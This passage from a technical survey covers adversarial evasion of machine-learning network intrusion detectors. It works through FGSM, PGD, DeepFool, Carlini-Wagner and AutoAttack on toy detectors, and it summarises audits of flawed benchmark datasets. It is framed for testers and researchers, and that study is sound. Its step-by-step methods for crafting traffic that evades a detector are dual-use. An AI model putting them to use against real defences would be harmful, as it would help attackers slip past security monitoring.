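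Bao and colleagues found a weaker condition for linear models. Convex losses can be calibrated under attack if no feature vector is almost equally likely to belong to either class. This condition is hard to meet in intrusion detection because a benign trigger, such as an authorised scan, may have the same features as a hostile scan. Where convex losses work, Frank also bounded how fast the robust error falls with the surrogate risk, but the bound depends on the distribution of the traffic, which an operator does not know.

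### Detectors from a fixed family

All these theorems compare a model with the best of all possible functions. Engineers choose a detector from a much smaller family, such as linear models or neural networks of a certain size, and even the best member of that family may have a sizeable error. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a dissertation posted in December 2025, develops bounds for this situation. An H-consistency bound, where H stands for the family, has the form

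error(h) − lowest error in H ≤ g(risk(h) − lowest risk in H)

for every model h in the family and some increasing function g. Consistency describes only what happens in the limit, whereas such a bound also applies to a model whose loss is merely close to the minimum.

Zhong gives bounds of this kind for the common losses in ordinary classification, for both linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer. Zhong also shows that under attack, convex losses and the unshifted sigmoid have no useful bound, given mild assumptions that most model families meet. Restricting the model therefore does not restore the guarantee that convex losses lack in the general theory. The ρ-margin loss does have bounds under attack, for both linear models and these networks.

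Even those positive results contain a quantity that no one can measure, which Zhong calls the minimisability gap. It is the difference between the lowest average loss that any single model in the family can reach and the average from picking the best model separately for each flow. The gap disappears for the ordinary error rate if the family contains every possible function, but under attack it generally remains even then, because changing the score at one point also affects neighbouring flows.

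There is some evidence that the choice of loss matters in practice. In a small illustration with linear classifiers and a budget of 0.1, Bao and colleagues found that training with a convex shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of examples close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push across, compared with 1.2% for a nonconvex shifted ramp loss. The hinge classifier made fewer errors when there was no attack. In experiments on three image datasets, Zhong added a smoothness term to cross-entropy and related losses. The resulting classifiers were more accurate, both with and without an attack, than those trained with TRADES, a leading method. None of these experiments used network traffic.

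### The attacker's loss is a surrogate too

So far the attacker has always found the change that raises the loss most. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this may be the wrong change to look for, because the attacker wants a wrong label and a higher loss does not always produce one. The loss is an upper bound on the error rate, so the defender can keep errors low by minimising it, but an attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

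Their example has K classes, and ten classes, as in UNSW-NB15, make it concrete. Suppose an attacker can turn a flow into either of two versions:

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | Labelled correctly |
| Version B | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Labelled wrongly |

In version A, the detector spreads its probability across all the classes, with the correct class narrowly ahead. In version B, it splits the probability between the correct class and one wrong class, and the wrong class gets more. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses version A because the correct class has a lower probability there, so a tester who relied on this attack would record the flow as safe from evasion even though version B is misclassified.

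With K classes, the loss on a correctly labelled flow can be anything up to ln K, and the loss on a wrongly labelled one can be as low as ln 2. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore come from either a correct or a wrong label. For two classes this range disappears, because ln K equals ln 2. Cross-entropy is then ln(1 + e^(−t)), which rises whenever the margin t falls, so the allowed change that maximises the loss also minimises the margin. If any allowed change produces a wrong label, this one does.

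A detector that only separates malicious from benign traffic is thus free of this fault. It affects detectors that name the family of attack, and there the attacker's aim differs again. Getting a scan labelled as a denial-of-service attack still raises an alert. Suppose that one altered flow gets 5% for its true family, 94% for another attack family and 1% for benign. Its cross-entropy is 3.0, but it has not evaded the detector. Another gets 45% for its true family and 55% for benign. Its cross-entropy is only 0.8, and it gets through. To test such a detector for evasion, one should maximise

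score for benign − highest score of any attack family.

If the largest value within the budget is positive, an evasion exists. If it is negative, none does.

Robey and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for classification in general. The attacker maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the resulting example. Because the two sides optimise different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum. They proved that an attacker who finds the true maximum will produce a misclassified example whenever one exists.

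BETA (Best Targeted Attack) searches for this maximum separately for each wrong class. It moves the input in small steps that increase the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score, and brings the input back within the budget after each step. It then keeps the candidate with the largest gap. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per input.

The tests of BETA used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Across seven classifiers trained to resist attacks, ten steps of BETA left accuracy 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points lower than forty steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that increases the cross-entropy step by step. Using cross-entropy as the attack's objective therefore made the classifiers look slightly more robust than they were. On nine of the strongest published models, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a much slower combination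 of four attacks. One of those four, which, like BETA, targets particular classes, did as well as BETA or slightly better when run alone. The theory is more useful for explaining why such attacks work well than for improving on them.

Training on BETA's examples helped in a different way, by limiting a decline in accuracy late in training. When classifiers train against the standard attack, their accuracy under attack on new images often peaks and then declines as training continues, which researchers call robust overfitting. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 39.5% with the standard attack but only from 45.2% to 45.0% with BETA. The peaks were about equal, so anyone who stops training at the right moment gains little from BETA. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the mismatched objectives. If that were the whole explanation, robust overfitting should not occur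 with two classes, where the objectives agree, but their experiments did not cover that case.

### What a low loss guarantees

No training run reaches the minimum that the consistency theorems describe, so a simpler calculation is more useful for a finished detector. With two classes, a wrong label means that the detector gave the correct one a probability of at most 50%, so each error adds at least ln 2, about 0.69, to the total loss. If the average worst-case loss on malicious flows is 0.05, at most 0.05/0.69, or about 7%, of them can evade the detector. This calculation holds for cross-entropy on any traffic. It is consistent with the counterexample, where the loss never falls below 0.69 and so the calculation allows an error rate of 100%.

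The average has to cover malicious flows only, because the many benign flows in real traffic would otherwise hide the missed attacks. The guarantee also weakens when the operator raises the alert threshold to suppress false alarms. At the probability cut-off of 0.91 worked out earlier for a model trained on balanced classes, a missed attack may have a loss of only 0.094, so the same average of 0.05 allows 53% of malicious flows to get through.

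A low loss is also a poor way to choose between detectors, because the one with the lower cross-entropy can make more errors, as in the two-flow example of the previous section. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under attack, a model that gets nearly everything wrong can have a lower worst-case loss than one that makes no errors. The only losses that always rank models in the same order as their errors, with or without an attacker, are rescaled versions of the zero-one error. The paper also reports a pair of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the one with the higher accuracy under attack had the higher cross-entropy. Its attack uses a smooth function of the scores to guide the search for altered inputs, but the final evaluation counts errors. Operators can also count errors when they compare detectors.

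The 7% figure applies only to the flows used to measure the loss. A large neural network can reach a very low worst-case loss on its training flows and do much worse on new ones, as the classifiers with robust overfitting did. The loss should therefore be measured on flows not used in training, though even those may not resemble future attacks.

The calculation also assumes that the measured loss is the true maximum over all allowed changes. If the search misses the worst change, as it did at first in Biggio and colleagues' neural-network tests, the measured loss is too low and the 7% limit no longer holds. Checking every allowed change to dozens of features is rarely practical, so both training and testing depend on the changes that an attack algorithm finds.

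## How fast gradient sign, projected gradient and DeepFool attacks work

Most attack algorithms use the detector's gradients to decide how to change a network flow. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent try to increase the loss while keeping the change within a set limit. DeepFool has no such limit and searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

A linear detector with three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, is enough to compare them. Its score, after subtracting the alert threshold, is

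f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.3

and a positive score raises an alert. The attacker's malicious flow has the features (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), which gives a score of 1.5 and a cross-entropy loss of ln(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.20.

### One step of fixed size

Close to the original flow, the loss changes almost in a straight line. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, a change δ adds about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ to the loss. When no feature may move by more than ε, each of these terms is largest if its feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

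x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

For the example flow, g is −0.18 × (2, −1, 2), or (−0.36, 0.18, −0.36). The method therefore lowers the first and third features and raises the second, each by ε. The score falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 2) = 5ε. A step of 0.2 leaves the score at 0.5, so the detector still raises an alert. A step of 0.5 lowers the score to −1.0 and evades the detector, although a step of 0.3 would have reached the threshold. The method tests only the step size the tester picked.

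For a linear detector with two labels, no other change within the budget raises the loss more. The worst-case loss on a malicious flow is then exactly

ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − f(x)))

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their absolute values, here 5. The failed step of 0.2 therefore proves that no change within a budget of 0.2 evades this detector. With a neural network, a failed step proves nothing of the kind, since the slopes may change on the way.

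The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation per input and worked surprisingly well on early neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the altered digits. A linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

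### Why the number of features matters

Researchers had suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, a sign step changes the score by

ε × m × n.

For a given step size ε, the effect on the score grows with the number of features n. In the example, a step of 0.2 in each of 3 features with an average weight of 5/3 lowers the score by 0.2 × 5/3 × 3 = 1.0. A detector with 12 features, the same average weight and the same initial score of 1.5 would need a step of only 0.075 in each feature to bring the score to zero. With 123 features, the step would be about 0.007.

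Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because its effects on the score mostly cancel. With 100 weights of size 1 and ε = 0.1, a sign step changes the score by 10, while a step with random signs typically changes it by about 1.

The argument assumes that adding features doesn't change the average weight or the initial score, but it may change both. The same ε also allows a larger overall change when there are more features. With n features, a sign step has L2 length ε√n, so a step with ε = 0.2 has length 0.35 with three features and 2.2 with 123. Some of the apparent growth in vulnerability comes from setting the budget per feature.

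Some evidence from network data supports the argument. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, trained detectors on between 12 and 123 features from a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Attacks generally succeeded more often against detectors with more features, although in several configurations the success rate fell between 12 and 30 features before rising. The attacks could alter any feature, including ones that a real attacker might be unable to change, so the extra features may matter less in practice.

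However, neural networks often consist of many linear pieces joined together, so they are not linear overall. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined which pieces an attack passes through. An original input and its altered version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The paper concluded that this falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

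In a slightly different measurement, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) found that the network's raw score for the new label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, along the path from an image to its adversarial version. The two findings are compatible, since a line made of many short pieces can still be almost straight. This near-linearity probably explains why a single step works so often, but it doesn't guarantee that the initial slope will stay accurate along the path.

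### Repeated steps within a budget

A curved detector shows how a single step can go wrong. Suppose that a detector uses one feature, the scaled average packet size, and treats values around 0.7 as normal. Its score is

f(x) = 50(x − 0.7)² − 0.5.

A malicious flow at 0.5 has a score of 1.5. With a budget of 0.4, the fast gradient sign method moves it to 0.9, on the far side of the normal range, where the score is again 1.5. Two steps of 0.1 from the original position, with the gradient recomputed before each, move the flow to 0.7, where its score is −0.5 and it evades the detector.

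Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described such an attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and called it the basic iterative method:

x(t+1) = clip(x(t) + α × sign(g(t)))

Here α is the size of each step. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to the edge of the budget. It also keeps features within their valid range. In their experiments, each step changed a pixel's brightness by one level on a 0–255 scale. For a budget of 16 levels they took 20 steps, enough to reach the edge of the budget without too much computation.

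In a test on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the iterative method caused more errors than the single-step method for budgets below 48 levels. Above that, the single-step method caused more errors, but only because it added so much noise that even people could not recognise the pictures.

Taking several small steps works no better than taking one large step against the linear detector, because its slopes have the same signs everywhere. With a budget of 0.35 and steps of 0.1, the score falls from 1.5 to 1.0, then 0.5, then 0, and a final step of 0.05 takes it to −0.25. A single sign step of 0.35 ends at the same point.

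Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of this attack. After each step, it projects the altered input onto the nearest point within the budget. Under the L-infinity norm, this projection is the clipping just described. Under the L2 norm, it scales down the whole change if its length exceeds the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses PGD to approximately solve the inner maximisation in the worst-case loss, and describes the fast gradient sign method as its one-step version.

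Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points within the budget so that the result would not depend on one poor starting point. For individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they restarted it 100,000 times. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. If so, testing a model with PGD would also test it against that whole class of attacks.

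The experiment could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, as the researchers acknowledged. It also measured the loss, but evasion depends on the predicted label. In later tests, standard PGD failed badly on some models where other attacks succeeded.

The basic iterative method and PGD often differ only in PGD's random start. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library, implements the basic iterative method as L-infinity PGD without a random start, according to its *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documentation. elShehaby and Matrawy used this library for all three of their attacks: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and PGD. The two iterative attacks generally succeeded more often than the single-step attack, but their agreement is weak evidence because they are almost the same attack.

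### The nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to estimate how far an input is from being misclassified. For a linear detector the answer is exact. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which means moving along the weight vector w. Moving by t × w changes the score by t‖w‖₂², so the shortest change that brings the score to zero is

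r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) × w

and its length is f(x)/‖w‖₂. The weights (2, −1, 2) have an L2 norm of 3. The shortest change is therefore −(1.5/9) × (2, −1, 2), or (−0.33, 0.17, −0.33), with a length of 0.5. If the operator raised the alert threshold by 0.3, the length would fall to 0.4.

For a curved detector with two labels, DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point.
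2. Treat the detector as linear there, and apply the formula with the gradient in place of w.
3. Move to the resulting point, and stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from there.

The method may end exactly on the boundary or just short of it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total change by 1.02 to push the input across. The steps below apply the method to the packet-size detector, whose boundary is at 0.6.

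| Step | Packet size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.5975 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.59997 | 0.0003 |
| After multiplying the total change by 1.02 | 0.602 | −0.02 |

DeepFool uses Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. PGD with a budget of 0.4 would continue towards 0.7, where the score is lowest. An attacker who fears the operator will slightly lower the threshold might prefer PGD's answer, for the reason Biggio and colleagues gave in their PDF experiments. DeepFool's answer is more useful to a tester who wants to know how small a change is enough.

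With more than two labels, each alternative has its own boundary. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one and moves towards the nearest. If z_k is the raw score of label k and z_c that of the current label, the estimated distance is

|z_k − z_c| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_c‖₂

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the features. Suppose that a detector labels a flow as a scan and has three alternatives:

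| Alternative label | Gap in score | Length of gradient difference | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Denial of service | 1.2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Password guessing | 2.0 | 5 | 0.40 |

DeepFool moves the sample toward the password-guessing class because the scores change fastest in that direction, even though that class has the largest score gap. A password-guessing label would still raise an alert, so a tester measuring evasion would have to restrict the algorithm to the boundary with benign traffic.

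The L-infinity version changes the calculation in one respect. If every feature may move by the same amount r, a linear score can fall by r × ‖w‖₁, so the smallest sufficient r is f(x)/‖w‖₁. For the linear detector this is 1.5/5, or 0.3, and the change is

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₁) × sign(w).

The DeepFool step has the same direction as the fast gradient sign step, but DeepFool calculates the size. The table compares the results on the linear detector before DeepFool adds the extra 2%.

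| Change | Altered flow | L2 length | Largest change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step of 0.2 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Sign step of 0.5 | (0.10, 0.90, 0.00) | 0.87 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| DeepFool, L2 | (0.27, 0.57, 0.17) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | (0.30, 0.70, 0.20) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0 |

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools a neural network. It takes the best step at each point, but those steps may not add up to the smallest total change. At the nearest point on the boundary, the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) points out that DeepFool's result may lie on the boundary without meeting this condition, and adds a projection step that turns the change towards a right angle. The distance that either algorithm finds is an upper limit on the smallest distance, so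 a detector may be easier to evade than DeepFool suggests.

### Carlini-Wagner and saliency-map attacks

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches harder for a small change, at the cost of more computation. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest other score − target label's score, −κ)

where the second term falls as the target label overtakes the others, and κ sets how far ahead it should finish. The constant c balances the size of the change against success, and the attack tries different values to find a small one that works. Carlini and Wagner compared seven ways to express success. Cross-entropy was the worst and led to changes up to three times as large as the best, which used the gap between raw scores. The saliency-map attack, which they used for comparison, tries to change as few features as possible. It uses gradients to choose a pair of features that raises the target label's score and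 lowers the others, changes that pair, and repeats. On the linear detector, an attacker needs to alter at least two features, since even setting the first one to zero leaves a score of 0.3.

### DeepFool's measurements against the sign method

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on image classifiers in 2015. They divided the L2 length of each change by the image's L2 length and averaged the results. The last column gives results for the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues, which they ran only on the smaller networks.

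| Network and images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

On LeNet, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with 20 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than four seconds for the older method. This speed made it practical to compute small changes for large networks, and the team also used those changes to retrain classifiers.

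The comparison with the sign method favors DeepFool. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest ε that fooled it on 90% of the images and applied that ε to every image, including those that needed a smaller change. Measuring changes with the L2 norm also puts the sign method at a disadvantage, because the method moves every pixel by the same amount, even pixels that barely affect the score. If 99 of a linear detector's 100 features had only a minute effect on the score, the smallest successful sign step would be nearly ten times as long as DeepFool's change, although the largest change to any feature would be almost the same. When the team used the L-infinity norm, the averages for LeNet on MNIST were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the sign method, so the gap shrank from a factor of five to less than three.

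Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method with a separate ε for each image. On ImageNet, when any wrong label counted as success, its average L-infinity change was 0.004, the same as for their own attack. Their L2 attack found smaller changes than DeepFool, averaging 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST and 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10. The exact ratios deserve some caution because Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool for this test, but DeepFool's distances were clearly not the smallest possible.

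### The same boundary with a lower loss

Multiplying the linear detector's weights and bias by ten changes the weights to (20, −10, 20) and raises the flow's score from 1.5 to 15. Every flow keeps its label, but the loss on this flow falls from 0.20 to 0.0000003.

The distance to the boundary stays the same. The L2 norm of the weights is now 30 and their L1 norm is 50, so the shortest changes are still 15/30 = 0.5 and 15/50 = 0.3. Training can thus drive the loss on a correctly labelled flow towards zero just by enlarging the weights, without making the detector any harder to evade. The ordinary loss measures how confident the detector is about the recorded flow, not how far an attacker has to move it.

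The worst-case loss does depend on the distance. When the weights grow tenfold, it rises from 0.97 to 5.01 with a budget of 0.4, which is enough to evade either version, but falls from 0.47 to 0.007 with a budget of 0.2, which is too small to evade either.

Larger weights can also disable an attack without making the detector safer. The tenfold increase makes the gradient of the loss about 60,000 times smaller. With a hundredfold increase, the gradient is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural-network software commonly uses, and the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method and PGD leave the flow unchanged, and a tester would record a perfect defence. DeepFool would still find the right distance if it worked from the raw scores, because the scaling factor cancels when DeepFool divides the score by its gradient.

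This happened with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that it increased the average total size of the raw scores from 5.8 to 482. Existing attacks succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the raw scores, succeeded every time. It needed somewhat larger changes than on ordinary networks, at 1.7 instead of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.36 instead of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, so distillation had some effect, but far less than it had appeared to against existing attacks.

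### The standard attack suite in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually measure the robustness of image classifiers with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The steps start large and halve when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
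- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search but replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Like DeepFool, it works with a linear approximation of the boundary.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients.

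The combination matters because an attack can fail badly on one model and work well on another. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, APGD-CE reduced accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, whereas the full suite reduced it to 40.2%. The classifier's gradients were almost all zero, and Croce and Hein could restore PGD's effectiveness by dividing the raw scores by a constant. They also ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

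AutoAttack was still the usual choice in the past two years. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used it alongside the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version that left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tested a quarter of the images. The paper acknowledges that some borderline inputs would survive as a result.

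When a suite tests a single budget, its ranking can also depend on which budget it uses. Suppose that every flow is 0.25 from the boundary of detector A, while for detector B half the flows are at 0.1 and half at 0.5. B resists half the attacks at a budget of either 0.2 or 0.3, while A resists all of them at 0.2 and none at 0.3. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observed such reversals with real classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers*. When they varied the budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in AutoAttack's L2 ranking.

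They recommend attacks that find the smallest successful change for each input, because a tester can then work out the result for every budget. DeepFool was originally designed to find such changes, but their pool of seven attacks of this kind does not include it. On 13 models not used to design their combinations of attacks, the largest combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on 12 models under the L2 norm and on 10 under the L-infinity norm. The L-infinity differences were all below one percentage point, so AutoAttack remains a strong test at any budget a tester chooses.

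An attack's results can also depend on the software used to run it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each the same maximum number of calls to the model. It found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results.

Intrusion-detection researchers cannot run AutoAttack unchanged. Its targeted DLR formula needs at least four labels, so it does not work on a detector that only separates malicious from benign traffic. A tester can lower the raw malicious score instead. Its Square Attack component alters square patches of an image, which have no counterpart in a list of packet counts and durations. AutoAttack also has no rules about which features an attacker can alter. Studies such as elShehaby and Matrawy's still use the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method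 and PGD. When those attacks fail, a tester should check whether the gradients have vanished before concluding that the detector is robust.

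## What audits of the benchmark datasets found

The gradients that guide an evasion attack depend on what the detector has learned, and a detector can learn patterns in its training data that are unrelated to malicious behavior. Whoever builds a dataset on a test network decides which machines attack, which ones browse the web, when each attack runs and how software divides the traffic into flows. Any of these decisions can create an incidental pattern that separates malicious flows from benign ones, and a model that relies on such a pattern has learned a shortcut.

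The time-to-live value (TTL) in UNSW-NB15 is the best-known example. The sender's operating system starts this counter at a fixed number, commonly 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each hop lowers it by one. Different machines produced the dataset's benign and malicious traffic, so the TTL helps identify the machine. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) found in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* that the TTL and protocol features alone separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy.

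Suppose a detector uses only these features, gives its chosen label a probability of 98%, and is wrong on 2% of flows. Its average cross-entropy is about 0.10 (−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02), although it has learned nothing about attacks. If an attacker gives a malicious flow the values typical of benign traffic, the loss on that flow rises to about 3.9 (−ln 0.02). Test flows from the same recording would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same trace.

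### Errors in CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the packet recordings of CICIDS2017 and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the packets into flows. The program ended a flow at the first FIN packet, which marks the end of one side's data, but a TCP connection closes only when both sides have sent one. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, could tell the fragments of different attacks apart by features such as header length, which depended on the attack tool.

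The labels were also flawed, because the dataset's creators marked every flow between an attacker and a victim during a set period as malicious without checking its contents. Many of these flows were failed or empty connections. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows, moved the empty connections into a separate "attempted" category, and trained a random forest on each version of the dataset.

| Attack class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
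|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| All classes, weighted by size | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average stayed at 0.99 throughout, so a researcher who looked only at that number would have seen no change. The cross-site scripting result rests on about seven test flows. For the bot class, the original model had learned to recognise failed connections. It relied on RST packets, which reset a connection, because the botnet's control server had rejected two out of three connections. In the repaired data, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of a bot. That may be another shortcut, since the experiment counted the failed connections as benign.

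Correcting the data made these attacks easier to classify, so the original errors did not inflate every score. Still, a high score on the repaired data does not prove that a detector is useful. For example, the tool behind the DoS Hulk class sent requests to close each connection when it should have kept it open, which made the attack ineffective, yet the random forest scored 0.99 on this class in all three versions of the data.

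In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and reported errors in how the attacks were run and the features computed, and in the documentation and labels. They reconstructed the labelling rules and released corrected data. Their repository, *CNS2022 Code* (2022), tells users to delete one capture file because it contains the previous day's traffic and creates duplicate flows. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that two classes in the same dataset, FTP password guessing and a slow denial-of-service attack, contain only connection requests and resets, so neither attack took place.

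### Faults that new labels cannot fix

Flood and colleagues examined more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets, including the two Canadian ones and UNSW-NB15. They grouped flows by destination port and by the number of bytes sent each way, found an example from each group in the packet recordings, and checked what it did. They identified six recurring faults:

- flows with too little variety
- features that give away the label but have no connection with how the attack works
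- unclear reasons for calling traffic malicious
- wrong labels
- attacks that failed and left only trivial traffic
- differences that come from network faults and make the task look harder than it is

They also trained a random forest on one feature at a time to separate each attack class from the background traffic. The totals below show how many classes in each of the three datasets most relevant here could be separated with an F1 of at least 0.95 using a single feature.

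| Dataset | Classes measured | Classes that one feature identifies |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 12 | 9 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 | 10 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 2 |

Flood and colleagues saw few connections between the attacks and the individual features that identified them. A single feature can still be a fair clue, since a flood of traffic does differ from web browsing. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial TCP window size, a connection setting, identified the Hulk attack almost perfectly. In CICIDS2017, which contains the same attack, a forest using that feature classified no Hulk flows correctly.

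Lack of variety also undermined comparisons between models. All the denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 hit the same web page, so 97% of the values for total bytes returned were within 1% of 11,595, a size that never occurred in the benign traffic. LUCID, a neural network that reads 100 values per flow, reached 99.7% accuracy on this data, and so did a random forest with three features. LUCID may do better than the random forest on more varied traffic, but this test could not show whether it does.

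A second reanalysis showed that data errors can greatly change a method's measured performance. It examined CADE, which is designed to recognise kinds of attack missing from its training data. CADE's F1 on the infiltration attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 0.9999. It fell to 0.05 without the timestamp, which had helped identify the attacks because each took place within a short period. With corrected labels and still no timestamp, it rose to 0.996, but the score for password guessing over SSH, a remote-login protocol, fell to zero.

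*Pillars of Sand* (Engelen, Flood and colleagues, 2022), an earlier audit with several of the same researchers, checked 67 attack classes in five datasets and found similar problems. In 41 classes, at least one fault affected more than half the flows, and only 10 classes had no faults. A small network that learned to compare pairs of flows exceeded 95% accuracy on nearly every class after training on 200 samples.

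Removing exact duplicates still leaves repetition in the data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) deleted duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from corrected CICIDS2017 data, but 171,634 denial-of-service flows remained, almost as many as in Engelen's repaired version. Many flows that Flood and colleagues regard as near-identical must therefore differ in small details, and a random split will put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

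Some of the audit's findings rest on judgement. Flood and colleagues did not ask the datasets' creators to verify them, and one of the automatic checks raised about 20% false positives on a dataset kept aside to test it. They stress that flawed datasets remain useful for many purposes. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey, links the six faults to poor results in operational networks, but the audit did not test any detector in such a network.

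### Shortcuts inside trained detectors

An audit of a dataset shows which shortcuts are available, but a particular model may not use them. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, a tool for checking the model itself. It takes a trained model and its training data, and extracts a decision tree that reproduces the model's decisions as closely as possible. An expert can then read the tree from the top. If the first question tests the TTL, the model probably relies on a shortcut.

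Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose results they could reproduce, and found shortcuts, spurious correlations and models that failed on inputs unlike their training data. They see such faults as one reason network operators are reluctant to deploy models whose decisions they cannot follow. However, if Trustee's trees are small enough to read, they may leave out some of what a large neural network does.

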